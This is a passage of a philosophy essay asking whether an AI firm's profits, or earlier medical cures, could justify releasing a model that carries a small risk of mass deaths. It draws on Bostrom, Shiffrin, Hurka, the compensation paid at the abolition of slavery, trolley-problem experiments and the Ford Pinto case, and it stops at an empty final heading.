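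On this argument, missed opportunities count against a war only if the country had a duty to provide the benefit and the war prevents it from doing so. A rich country that fights to recover its land could have spent the money on a new television for everyone in the world, but the missing televisions don't count against the war, because nobody was owed one. With this limit, the argument doesn't rely on the claim that a state must always do the most good, which Hurka rejected in discussing the Gulf War.

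Counted this way, money can represent many lives. A 2015 estimate put the cost of saving a life through the most effective anti-poverty programmes at $3,000 to $4,000. At $4,000 each, saving the 50,000 lives that the AI firm needs with a multiplier of 50 would cost $200 million, a thousandth of the $200 billion.

But most firms wouldn't spend the money that way. B is the difference between what happens if the firm releases the model and what happens if it waits. If its profits would go to dividends and data centres, the people whom a charity could have saved will die in both cases, so their deaths don't affect B. The firm also can't appeal to a duty to save them that it doesn't intend to fulfil, because neglecting any such duty is grounds for complaint against the firm.

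A firm that had signed a binding pledge to give a tenth of the profits to effective charities would be in a different position. Its $20 billion would save 5 million people at $4,000 each. The cheapest opportunities would run out long before the money was spent, but saving far fewer people would still meet a multiplier of 50. This conclusion is uncomfortable for a threshold deontologist, because the same reasoning would permit her to murder a miser and give away his $1 million, saving 250 people.

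She can reply that murder isn't the only way to raise $1 million. Likewise, the firm could borrow $200 million, or ask its 100 million investors and savers for $2 each, and donate the money to save 50,000 people without endangering anyone. The reply holds even if the firm has no duty to give that much. Suppose a woman escaping from a burning building would risk her life by carrying anything out. She needn't save the baby she passes, but if she takes the risk, she may not save a parrot instead. Similarly, a firm that needn't give to charity still can't endanger strangers to save lives when it could save as many for a small sum. Its excuse is weaker than the woman's, because the risk it takes is to other people.

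### Cures that arrive later

Delay might also lead to deaths for reasons unrelated to profits. If advanced AI will cure diseases, deaths from those diseases during the delay are among the harms of delaying. This argument depends on the public benefits that the example left out, and even someone who ranks lives above money has to answer it.

The most developed version is Bostrom's. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is not a safe choice. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that building it kills everybody at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as

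(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model ignores who gains and who loses, and treats the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the next one. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die at once.

Bostrom's later models include safety research, which reduces the danger during a delay while people go on dying. The best delay in these models is usually under ten years, unless the danger is very high and safety research is slow. He favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. When the initial risk is low, he finds it best to launch as soon as possible.

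The AI firm imposes a 1 in 8 million risk on each person. About 62 million people die each year, and if releasing the model a year earlier saved 1 in 1,240 of them, the release would meet a multiplier of 50. The threshold is much easier to reach this way than through the investors' losses.

One reply is that the firm would cause the deaths in the disaster but only allow the deaths from disease. This distinction doesn't matter when we choose whom to rescue. If you can save either 100 people from an arsonist's fire or 101 from a fire that lightning started, it seems right to save the 101. The distinction matters here because the firm would be creating one of the dangers. But the patients still count in B, because thresholds exist for cases in which someone must do harm to prevent deaths she would otherwise allow. The distinction explains why the firm must save 50 patients, rather than one,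 for each expected victim.

Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient takes the risk for himself, while a release would impose it on everyone, including healthy people who would rather wait. Bostrom recognises that the old, sick and poor have more reason than others to want an early launch. Not everyone of a given age agrees, however. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, writes at 58 that AI could kill him before he turns 65, and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of his paper, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it may be part of a better view.

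The benefit is also speculative. A commercial model isn't superintelligence, and a cure has to be discovered, pass clinical trials and reach patients. Bostrom himself cites trials when he doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would quickly reduce deaths. If trials take up most of the time, delaying the model by a year may delay the cure by much less than a year. Still, someone who counts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster can't ignore a small chance of a cure. If an early release has a 1% chance of bringing forward by a year a treatment that saves 1 million people annually, it saves 10,000 lives in expectation, which is enough for a multiplier of 10 but not for 50.

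The firm may also have safer ways to save as many people. The $200 million in donations would save 50,000, though not the same people, and a woman with Alzheimer's disease gains nothing when a charity prevents malaria. She has a reason to care about the difference, but the firm has no special duty to her and can't easily explain why it must save her rather than someone else. If AI could end ageing, no charity could match it, and this reply would fail. The firm would then have to show that releasing its model a year early makes such a cure likelier. It could also spend the year letting medical researchers use the model under supervision, which would preserve most of the chance of a cure and expose the public to less danger.

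## Whether lost profits are harms, and whether investors may complain of them

An earlier cure would prevent deaths, so it counts toward B. The $200 billion is harder to classify, because someone who follows Hurka in counting economic harms but not economic gains has to know whether the AI firm's investors would lose money by waiting or only fail to gain it.

Philosophers often define a harm as whatever leaves a person worse off than she would otherwise have been. By that definition, a forgone profit is a harm, since the investor would have been richer with it. But a shop doesn't harm its customers by deciding not to hold a sale, though they would have been richer if it had. Most people call something a loss only when it takes a person below some baseline, and an investor's losses could be measured from several baselines.

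Suppose a saver paid $10,000 for shares in the AI firm, and they rose to $13,000 because other investors expected a profitable new model. Then the firm announces a year's delay, and the shares fall to $11,000. She has lost $2,000 compared with what she held the day before, but gained $1,000 compared with what she paid. If she had expected to have $15,000 by now, she is $4,000 short. She has lost nothing compared with what she was entitled to, because a shareholder owns a share of whatever remains after the firm pays its debts, and no one promised her a price.

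None of these baselines works for every case. The $13,000 already included investors' guess that the firm would release the model, so measuring from it counts a disappointed forecast as a harm, and the firm could increase the harm by advertising the release. Measuring from expectations has the same fault, and would count the most gullible investor as the most harmed. Measuring from entitlement avoids both problems but excludes too many harms. Few workers are entitled to keep their jobs for life, but a dismissed cleaner who can no longer pay her rent has been harmed on any sensible account.

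Lenders have a stronger case than shareholders. If $50 billion of the $200 billion is money that pension funds lent the firm to build data centres, the funds gave up money they already had and have a contract for its return. The remaining $150 billion looks more like a forgone gain, though a retired saver who has been living off her shares might reasonably disagree.

The decision itself also has a baseline. Hurka compares a war with doing nothing, where the country carries on as it would have without a cause for war. For the firm, doing nothing means keeping the model back, since the release is the act that needs justifying. Against that baseline, the profits are benefits of releasing, and a firm that calls them the cost of caution is treating the release as its starting point. This baseline doesn't help the pension funds, though, because their loans go unpaid if the firm does nothing.

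### Gold dropped from the air

The distinction matters only if preventing a harm can justify things that providing a benefit can't. In "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that it can. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island, who are comfortable but not rich. He can't land there, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He takes care to avoid hitting people, but one cube breaks a man's arm.

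The injured man keeps his gold and may well be better off overall. Shiffrin still thinks the donor wronged him and owes him compensation. She contrasts the donor with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to save him from a worse injury. The rescuer does nothing wrong, because he prevents a greater harm. The gold is what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, a good that neither removes nor prevents harm, and she denies that one may injure people without their consent to give them pure benefits.

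If pure benefits counted fully toward a threshold, the donor would easily meet it. Even if the broken arm is valued generously at $100,000, the island's gain of $500 million makes B 5,000 times H, far above any multiplier that threshold deontologists have suggested. Anyone who thinks the donor acted wrongly therefore has a reason to leave pure benefits out of B, or to count them for very little. The AI firm's position is worse than the donor's in one respect, since most of the people it endangers receive none of the gains.

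Some readers will think the donor may drop the gold as long as he pays for the arm. Others may object mainly to his method, because he could have used parachutes or a boat with a hired crew. The case is strong evidence that he owes something to the man he hurt, but weaker evidence that he should have kept his gold.

### Why harms might weigh more than benefits

Keating argues in *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* that harm should matter more than benefit because death, disability and disease take away abilities that people need whatever they want to do with their lives. The value of a benefit usually depends on the person's aims. Superb hand-eye coordination, for example, is essential to a tennis player but mostly wasted on a law professor. Keating adds that an unrequested benefit can interfere with a person's own plans. Because he thinks morality is mainly about what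 people owe each other, he concludes that avoiding serious physical harm has priority over making people better off.

The explanation fits talents better than money. The tennis player, the professor and a woodworker can all use $2,000, and Rawls listed income and wealth among the things people want whatever else they want. Keating contrasts physical harm with financial "losses", which he puts in quotation marks, but a large enough financial loss also takes away a person's power to run her life. His argument gives a reason to rank a crushed leg above a smaller pension, but little reason to treat losing $2,000 differently from failing to gain $2,000, since either leaves the saver with the same amount to spend.

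Consequentialists can also give harm extra weight. Slavny (2024), in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, points out that some forms of consequentialism can accommodate parts of Keating's theory, and that some of Keating's objections apply only to the aim of maximising wealth. An economist could, for example, count harms double and still add them to gains. So the asymmetry between harms and gains doesn't by itself settle whether gains count for less or for nothing.

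A firm with $200 billion at stake might quote a famous remark by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that seems to allow gains to count. In his essay "Taking Rights Seriously", first published in The New York Review of Books in 1970, Dworkin says that a believer in rights can accept that a government may sometimes override them to protect other people's rights, to prevent a catastrophe, "or even to obtain a clear and major public benefit".

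However, the rest of the sentence, in brackets, undermines the firm's use of the quotation. Dworkin says there that anyone who accepts the third justification is treating the right in question as not among the most important, and the right not to be killed surely is among the most important. He also denies that a government may override a right just because it expects to do more good than harm, since a right that gave way so easily would be pointless. Moreover, he is writing about governments and the public's benefit, while the firm is a private company and the benefit in the example goes to its investors.

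### The objection about having children

An asymmetry strong enough to exclude profits may also exclude things that almost everyone accepts. D’Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, considers deontologists who think that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. He argues that they are committed to a surprising conclusion about parents:

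1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. An act that harms is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of an ordinary life are not dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

David Benatar reaches the same conclusion from the premise that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro's version doesn't need that premise, because a life with twice as much pleasure as pain could still fail the third step. If benefits counted for nothing, a single toothache in the child's life would make having the child wrong.

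D'Alessandro also describes a broader argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Even a drive to the shops can slightly delay other people, changing when they conceive and which children they have. The driver then helps to cause every harm in those children's lives. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, and benefits rarely make up for causing it, people should do as little as possible. D'Alessandro favours Charlotte Unruh's reply that when an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, judged before the event, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The drive changes who will be born, but it doesn't make any particular person's prospects worse. This reply doesn't help the AI firm, because its release raises the risk for everyone alive.

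A deontologist can answer the argument about children by limiting the asymmetry to cases where one person suffers the harm and another gets the benefit. A child's pleasures can then make up for the same child's pains, so having children is permissible, but an investor's profits still can't make up for a stranger's death. This seems the best way to keep profits out of B, but the limited asymmetry no longer explains why the donor wronged the man with the broken arm, since the same man got the gold. Shiffrin would rather keep her judgment about the gold, and she accepts that having children is a morally mixed act for which parents may owe their children something.

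The deontologist could instead count missed gains at a discount. Suppose the firm's investors would lose $50 billion that they hold and miss $150 billion in new profits, and that a missed dollar counts a tenth as much as a lost one. The total is $65 billion, or 6,500 lives at $10 million each. That is 6.5 times the 1,000 expected deaths, compared with 20 times when every dollar counts the same. The discount makes the release harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

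### Losses that come from someone's lawful choice

Even if something is a loss on every baseline, it might not count toward a threshold, because its source may matter. Hurka imagines that a country stops exporting its own oil, as it has a legal right to do, and pushes the world economy into a recession. He thinks preventing this recession can't help to justify a war. Then he supposes that in 1990 Iraq had occupied Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and had stopped all their oil production. The recession might be just as deep, but it would result from unjust aggression, and Hurka thinks preventing it would count in favour of war.

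The importing countries have a complaint against Iraq that they don't have against the country that keeps its own oil. The AI firm's investors are closer to importers dealing with the second country. If the firm waits, they lose money because it chose not to endanger strangers, which violates nobody's rights. If a rival had stolen the model, their losses would come from a wrong, and on Hurka's reasoning, preventing them would count for something. The weight of the same losses can therefore depend on who caused them and how.

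This test works better for money than for lives. A country may go to war only in response to a wrong that someone else has done or is about to do, so it makes sense that preventing wrongs is what counts in a war's favour. But a threshold deontologist who would torture one person to save a city from a bomb would presumably do the same to save it from an earthquake, which wrongs nobody. And if the exporting country sold grain instead of oil, and a million people would starve without it, many people would think the importers could take some by force. So deaths matter even when their cause is lawful or natural. If financial losses with such causes don't matter, this must be partly because they are financial.

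Another of Hurka's points favours the investors. An army must often pay for an expensive, accurate weapon when a cheap one would kill more civilians, but Hurka says that it can't be required to spend billions of dollars to save a few enemy civilians. Savings therefore count for something in deciding how to fight. But if $3 billion is too much to demand to save three civilians, that is $1 billion for each, and the AI firm's delay would cost $200 million for each expected death it averts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the delay asks too much. The army's spending is also part of the cost of achieving a just cause, whereas the firm's investors want the money for its own sake.

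### What investors agreed to

People who buy shares know that they may lose money, and the chance of a higher return is their reward for taking that risk. A delay caused by a safety problem is one of the ordinary risks of a new product, so an investor can hardly say that the firm wronged her when such a delay costs her the gains she hoped for. The people whom the disaster would kill did not agree to the risk and were not compensated for bearing it.

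Defenders of shareholders reply that managers can break the bargain too. The Cato Institute's *Business Ethics Gone Wrong* attacks the idea that managers should serve everyone a firm affects. It argues that investors in such a firm bear the same risk of loss as other investors but have less to gain. That complaint is fair against a firm that gives away profits to please its neighbours, but weaker against one that declines to put a million lives at risk, since reasonable investors should expect their managers to decline. The argument also leaves out that a shareholder can lose no more than she put in. If the disaster happened and the firm went bankrupt, its victims would bear the rest of the damage.

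Pension savers chose much less than this argument assumes. Employers enrol many of them, and a manager they have never met buys the shares. A fund that tracks the market buys shares in every large company, so a saver may own part of an AI firm without knowing it exists. The firm's cleaners didn't choose its strategy either, and they wouldn't share in the profits from a reckless one. Savers and cleaners agreed to the risk only in a weak sense, though they agreed to more than a villager who has neither a pension nor a job with the firm.

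Even an investor's full consent removes only her complaint that the firm treated her unfairly. It doesn't make her loss any smaller. Similarly, a mountaineer accepts the danger of falling, but when he falls, his injuries are as bad as anyone's, and rescuers still go out to find him. The investor's consent may be decisive for Voorhoeve, whose rule compares what each person can claim. But an economist who adds up how well or badly everyone fares can agree that she has no complaint and still include her $2,000 in the total.

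### Returns from wronging others

Kenneth Goodpaster, a business ethicist, gives a reason that doesn't depend on what investors knew. In "Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis" (1991) he agrees that managers have a special duty to their shareholders, like an agent's to a client. But he thinks this duty has a limit, which he calls the Nemo Dat Principle after a legal maxim meaning that nobody can give what he doesn't have. A shareholder may not endanger strangers to make herself richer, so she can't give a manager permission to do it for her, and she can't complain when the manager refuses. This applies to pension savers as much as to speculators, and it is consistent with the view that firms should serve only their shareholders.

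Goodpaster's principle seems right about what shareholders may demand, but using it to exclude their losses from B is circular, because the threshold is supposed to determine whether the release wrongs anyone. If $200 billion were enough to make the release permissible, the profits wouldn't come from a wrong, and the investors could ask for them. The principle can exclude the profits only if other grounds already show that the firm may not release the model to earn them.

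Cook's point that an act can wrong its victim even when it is right overall partly solves this problem. On his account, the release infringes the rights of the people it endangers whether or not the threshold is met. One can then hold that nobody has a claim to gains that depend on infringing other people's rights, so those gains can't justify the infringement. This argument is no longer circular, but it relies on a further moral claim that needs support from cases.

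The abolition of slavery in the British Empire is such a case. The act of 1833 freed more than 800,000 people. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes how the government agreed to pay slave owners £20 million as part of the compromise that secured the act. This was at most £25 for each person freed, and it came to 40% of government spending that year, according to the History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024). The people who had been enslaved received nothing. Only children under six became free at once, and the act forced adults into a system of "apprenticeship". Some owners thought the sum too small. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* includes a complaint from John Peterson, president of the governing council of St Vincent.

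The slave owners' losses were harms on most of the baselines above, since they were losing property they legally held, and many had borrowed against their estates. Yet hardly anyone now thinks these losses counted at all as a reason to keep people enslaved. It would be strange to say that they counted but were too small, since slavery would then have been justified if the owners had stood to lose enough. A better explanation is that the owners weren't morally entitled to what they lost, because nobody could have a moral right to own people, even though the law treated them as property.

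Whether to pay the owners is a separate question from whether their losses could justify slavery. Parliament might have paid because it thought the owners deserved the money, or because it could not pass the act otherwise. Someone who accepts the second reason can think it unjust to pay the owners and not the people they had enslaved, and still think the payment better than more years of slavery. Neither reason implies that slavery would have been permissible if Parliament had refused to pay. Similarly, a government could compensate the AI firm's savers for a delay without conceding that their losses could have justified the release.

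Slavery is an extreme case, and it differs from the AI firm's. The owners' income came directly from the people they wronged, while the firm's profits would come from willing customers, and the danger is a side effect. Some dangerous side effects are acceptable in ordinary business. A builder who uses a crane, for example, earns money from an activity that might kill a passer-by. The slavery case supports excluding gains that come from using people against their will, but it supports excluding gains from a risky product only to the extent that imposing the risk is also a serious wrong.

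### Repaying money and repairing a death

The savers can be compensated because money can replace money. An insurer can likewise replace a burnt warehouse, but not a night watchman who died in the fire. Keating adds that money can't fully repair the loss of a leg either, because even the best artificial leg leaves the victim with a different body and a different life. When a victim dies, American courts generally award her nothing for the loss of her life, since no payment can reach her, and mainly compensate her relatives. Keating reports that New York City juries between 1984 and 1993 awarded an average of over $1 million for a wrongful death and over $3 million for damage that the victim survived.

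The threat of lawsuits gives the firm little reason to wait. If a million people died and a court awarded $1 million for each, the firm would owe $1 trillion, which it couldn't pay. But the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, so the expected bill is only $1 billion, or 0.5% of what the firm would gain by releasing. Keating concludes that the law has to prevent irreparable injuries by regulating risks directly.

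The same reasoning makes a saver's loss less urgent, since she can in principle get back everything she lost. But some financial losses are irreparable too. Keating's example is a fire that destroys a person's home and everything in it. Insurance will pay for another house, but it can't bring back the life she had built there. Similarly, an 85-year-old saver who spends her last years in poverty won't benefit from a payment that arrives after her death.

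Compensation could remove the savers' complaint, but it would only move the loss to other people, and an economist's total would stay the same. A levy of $25 on each of the world's 8 billion people would raise the $200 billion, but avoiding the risk of the disaster is worth only $1.25 to each of them at the price used earlier. By that measure, they would be paying 20 times what their own safety is worth to them.

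### Asking the people at risk

Those 8 billion people include the savers. Some defenders of the firm therefore stress that much of the public would both run the risk and share the gain, through pensions and the taxes profitable companies pay. If the same people did both, the firm might not be using anyone for somebody else's benefit.

The arithmetic supports them when everyone at risk also stands to gain. Suppose the only people in danger were the firm's 100 million savers, and the disaster would still kill a million. Each saver would run a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, equivalent to losing $100 if each expected death is valued at $10 million, and would gain $2,000. Most would probably accept. The firm would then have a good case that it broke no constraint and wouldn't need to appeal to a threshold, even though the expected deaths would still be 1,000.

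A developer would still have to ask the people it puts at risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives, approaching a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether you agree to his jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. One difference he lists is that the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives may be at risk.

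Taking a 1% chance of death to save five minutes is a terrible trade, and taking a 1 in 100,000 chance for $2,000 is a good one by most people's standards, so the passengers' refusal is little evidence of what the savers would decide. The comparison is more useful for showing who bears the risk. The bridge is lifting to let a ship through, and a taxi that fell short might land on the ship's deck. The passengers can accept the danger for themselves, but not for the crew. In the AI firm's case, only one person in 80 is a saver, and the savers can't accept the risk for the other 79.

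Asking everyone separately would be impractical, and Häggström sees the deeper difficulty that nobody could ever carry out a large project if each person could veto it. If individuals couldn't refuse, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical model of consent doesn't suit projects of this size, but he thinks AI companies still need collective, democratic consent. That would take elections fought mainly over the risks of AI, with voters who understood them, and he wrote in August 2025 that neither existed.

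A vote would force savers to justify their gains to people who had none. Suppose the danger fell on one country of 250 million people, 100 million of whom were savers. The other 150 million would each run a risk valued at $40 and would have enough votes to stop the release. The savers could offer them $40 each for a total of $6 billion, 3% of the $200 billion, or a good deal more if the non-savers held out. Those who lost the vote would still face a risk they had refused, so the constraint would keep some force, though a fair vote might justify a lower multiplier. The result would bind only that country, so if the danger crossed its borders, the people outside would need their own vote.

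## What survey participants and courts decide when money is set against lives

A vote on the AI firm's release would show what the people at risk are willing to accept. The closest substitute is a set of experiments in which psychologists ask whether someone may harm one person to help others. Most of these experiments weigh lives against lives, but *Your Money or Your Life* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2013) describes an exception by the legal scholar John Mikhail. A train is heading for $5 million worth of new railway equipment, and a bystander can save the equipment by switching the train to a side track, where it will kill a man. None of Mikhail's participants thought throwing the switch was permissible.

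Their answer doesn't favour any of the four views over the others. Someone who ranks lives above money would refuse to throw the switch, but so would an economist who recognised no constraint, because $5 million is well below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation now puts on a life. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi 2015) reports that the US regulator of car safety used only $3 million around 2000, which would make the equipment worth more than the man. But that price applies only to small risks, and he would certainly die. Even an economist who ignored this difference would refuse if she used a multiplier of 2.

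The two views would give different answers if the sum were larger. At $10 million per life, equipment worth $5 billion would count as 500 lives. An economist who valued the man's life at $10 million and used a multiplier of 50 would throw the switch, and someone who ranks lives above money would not. The views would also give different answers if the risk were smaller. If the equipment were worth $5 million, as before, but the side track were nearly always empty, throwing the switch might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. The expected harm would then be $10,000, and the equipment would be worth 500 times as much. That version is closer to the AI firm's choice, and people's answers to it are much harder to guess.

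### When both sides stand to lose money

Gold and colleagues tested whether people treat the loss of money as they treat death when both sides stand to lose the same thing. In their first study, 546 volunteers each read one of ten stories online. A man called Peter is visiting a mine when a runaway coal trolley comes towards five miners. In half the stories, he can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will hit one miner. In the other half, he can stop it only by pushing a very large miner off a bridge into its path. The stories also differed in what each person would lose. The mildest loss was a rucksack containing a phone and a laptop. In that version, Peter can save five rucksacks by diverting the trolley towards another one or pushing one off the bridge.

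The second study used a story set in a Finnish spa, where a faulty camera is about to show five naked bathers on the internet. Peter can switch the broadcast to another sauna with one person in it, or push a sixth person in front of the camera to hide the five. Depending on the version, anyone shown will lose a contract worth £10,000, lose a job and never find another, suffer extreme distress, or be killed by religious extremists.

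| What each person would lose | Not wrong to divert the harm | Not wrong to push |
|---|---|---|
| Mine: life | 85% | 18% |
| Mine: both legs | 86% | 23% |
| Mine: use of broken legs | 89% | 28% |
| Mine: some weeks in bed with bruises | 83% | 14% |
| Mine: rucksack | 92% | 70% |
| Spa: life | 64% | 20% |
| Spa: job | 70% | 43% |
| Spa: £10,000 | 78% | 33% |
| Spa: peace of mind | 50% | 22% |

In every row, the good is five times the harm, so if people applied a single multiplier to all wrongs, the figures within each column would be about the same. In the first column, the figures for the mine are nearly the same, but in the second, 70% would push a rucksack and fewer than 30% would push a miner. This looks like evidence that people set a lower multiplier for damaging property than for harming people.

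Another explanation is that Peter doesn't touch anybody when he pushes a rucksack. In the spa, he has to shove a person into the room, whether that person would lose money or die. Only 33% accepted this when the person would lose £10,000, which was not reliably more than the 20% who accepted it when the person would die. So people seem to object to using someone's body even when the only loss is financial. The AI firm doesn't use anybody's body. The danger it creates is a side effect, like the danger to the one miner on the side track, which most participants accepted.

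Who owns the property may matter too. Gold and colleagues mention an experiment by Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon in which a child throws one of her mother's teacups at a toy truck to stop it from crushing five others. In that experiment, 92% thought the throw permissible, compared with 70% in the rucksack experiment. The mother loses one cup and keeps five, whereas the rucksacks belong to different people. Since the experiments also differ in other ways, the comparison only weakly supports the idea that a loss is harder to justify when someone else benefits.

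The same researchers later ran an experiment with real money, reported in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014). They set aside the price of a meal for each of several children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants, mostly students in England, watched a ball roll across a screen towards photographs of five children, who would lose their meals unless the participant diverted the ball towards one other child. Among the British participants, 80% diverted it, compared with 49% of the Chinese.

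When a second group only imagined the choice, the figures were 91% and 73%, so people may be readier to sacrifice one person in a questionnaire than in real life. The second group also considered a game show in which five contestants would each lose £100 unless the participant made one contestant lose £100 instead. Only 64% of the British and 33% of the Chinese would step in. Of the 20 British participants who wouldn't, nine said that nothing serious was at stake. These nine gave the money some weight, but not enough to interfere, even though the one contestant would also lose only money.

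### How many lives people want saved

None of these experiments varied the ratio of good to harm, but those that Nelkin and colleagues summarise did, and *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the percentages. In the story about the terrorist attack, 27% of participants thought the man should kill 99 bystanders to save 100 people, 48% thought he should kill one to save two, and 80% thought he should kill one to save 100. Each participant saw only one version, but if the groups were alike and each person has a fixed multiplier, about half have a multiplier no higher than 2 and a fifth have one above 100.

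Participants' answers depend heavily on the wording. The plan in those stories required a bystander's death, but the stories didn't explain how the plan would work. In a more detailed story, a missile is about to hit a house, and a man can stop it only by blowing it up in the air, which will kill people in the field below. Between 77% and 80% thought he should fire when he would save twice as many people as he killed, compared with about half in the vaguer story. In a later experiment with the missile, 72% would act even when four people were expected to die and five would be saved. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra detail. But the deaths in the field are also a side effect, not part of the plan, which may be another reason why more participants approved.

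Philosophers who defend thresholds usually have catastrophes in mind, such as the destruction of a city. If ordinary judgments are a guide, the threshold for causing deaths as a side effect may be only slightly above one life saved for each life lost. Which goods count would then matter even more in the AI firm's case. With a multiplier of 2, the release meets the threshold on the economist's sum and on the highest estimate of the deaths and hardship that waiting would cause, but it fails if the count includes only the lives that the release itself would save.

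Nelkin and colleagues also found that people care how high a victim's risk ends up. Participants thought a man should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0% to 25% to save two people, but not from 75% to 100%, although each adds one expected death. Asked to choose between raising the four bystanders' risk from 0% to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, they had no clear preference, although the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second 0.2. People who judge risks this way would probably not be much troubled by a 1 in 8 million risk, even when it falls on 8 billion people and the expected death toll is 1,000. That could be a reason to trust their judgment less when the population is so large.

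### The Ford Pinto and companies that price lives

Car makers face a choice more like the AI firm's, since a cheaper design can slightly raise the risk of death for many people. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. According to the court opinion in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*, the driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The court later cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

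The case became notorious because of an internal Ford analysis comparing the cost of a safer fuel system with the value of the lives it would save. Ford estimated that the change would cost $11 per car, or $137.5 million in total, and put the benefits at $49.6 million. It valued each death at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded a victim's estate. The analysis covered fires in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, so it didn't concern the design fault in Grimshaw's case. Viscusi points out that it was also a poor cost-benefit analysis, because compensation replaces a dead person's income and leaves out what people would pay to stay alive. Ford expected the change to prevent 180 deaths, so valuing each at about $700,000 would have made the benefits match the cost.

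General Motors valued a life at the same $200,000 in a 1973 memo on fuel fires, which made preventing the fires worth $2.20 per new car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. At the $7 million per life that economists were using by the time of a 1999 trial, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 per car. The jury in that trial awarded punitive damages of $4.8 billion, and one juror complained that to the company "we're just like numbers". But an economist using the $7 million figure would also have told the company to move the tank. As with Mikhail's train, the verdict doesn't show whether the jury objected to putting a price on lives or only to the price being too low.

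An experiment that Viscusi ran in 2000 does separate them. He describes his motive for it in *Corporate risk analysis*, where he argues that a company that weighs risk against cost is doing what its customers would want. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car maker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system. The system would have cost $400 for each of 100,000 cars and reduced each car's risk of a fatal fault by 1 in 10,000. Preventing each death would have cost $4 million, more than the $3 million at which the regulator then valued a life, so a cost-benefit analyst would have left the cars as they were.

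The mock jurors disagreed. When the company hadn't done any analysis and had thought the risk insignificant, 85% wanted to award punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million. When the company had done an analysis that valued each death at $800,000, the amount courts had awarded in compensation, about the same share wanted to award punitive damages, but the median award rose to $3.5 million. When it used the regulator's figure of $3 million per death, the share didn't fall, and the median award rose to $10 million. Simons says the jurors were more likely to punish a company that had done an analysis, but in Viscusi's later account only the size of the awards increased.

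The company that used $3 million should have fared better than the one that used $800,000 if jurors had objected only to a low price, and about the same if they had objected to any price at all. Viscusi explains the result by saying that jurors started from the company's figure and chose a higher one so that the penalty would hurt. That reflects how people pick numbers and has little to do with ethics. The steady 85% is better evidence of a moral judgment, because it suggests that most people thought it wrong to save $400 per car when ten people would die as a result, whether or not anyone had calculated the trade-off.

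Even so, the jurors may have counted money. At the regulator's price for a life, the $40 million saved was only 1.33 times the harm of the ten deaths, so a juror who accepted that price but required benefits of at least 1.5 times the harm would also condemn the car maker. The AI firm's $200 billion is 20 times the harm, so the same juror might still acquit the AI firm. The actual jurors also knew that someone had died and that the car maker had since improved the design, which a person deciding before the event wouldn't know.

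MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, finds the larger awards unsurprising after the controversy over the Pinto. If mock jurors remembered it, some may have been repeating a well-known condemnation of Ford. The experiment would then be weaker evidence of how they would judge a case that had not already been publicly condemned.

People demand less safety when they pay for it themselves. Viscusi quotes Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer's example of a regulation that would cost $100 billion and save ten lives a year for forty years. That is $250 million per life, close to the $200 million per expected death that the AI firm would lose by waiting. Breyer calculates that this is like paying an extra $48,077 for a car that cuts the risk of dying in it by 5%, which hardly anyone would do. But the buyer in his example decides for herself and keeps whatever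 money she doesn't spend. The people the AI firm endangers have no such choice, so their position is closer to Richard Grimshaw's than to the buyer's.

Punishing companies for the analysis could also make people less safe. In 2014 General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that it linked to 13 deaths. Valued at $9.1 million each, those deaths outweighed the $100 million cost of the recall, but Viscusi found no sign that the company had made this comparison. It had told staff to avoid words such as "defect". He suspects that the company had learned not to write such things down because it feared juries. An AI firm with the same fear might not estimate its 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and then neither regulators nor the public could object to the risk.

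### A cement plant that paid to keep polluting

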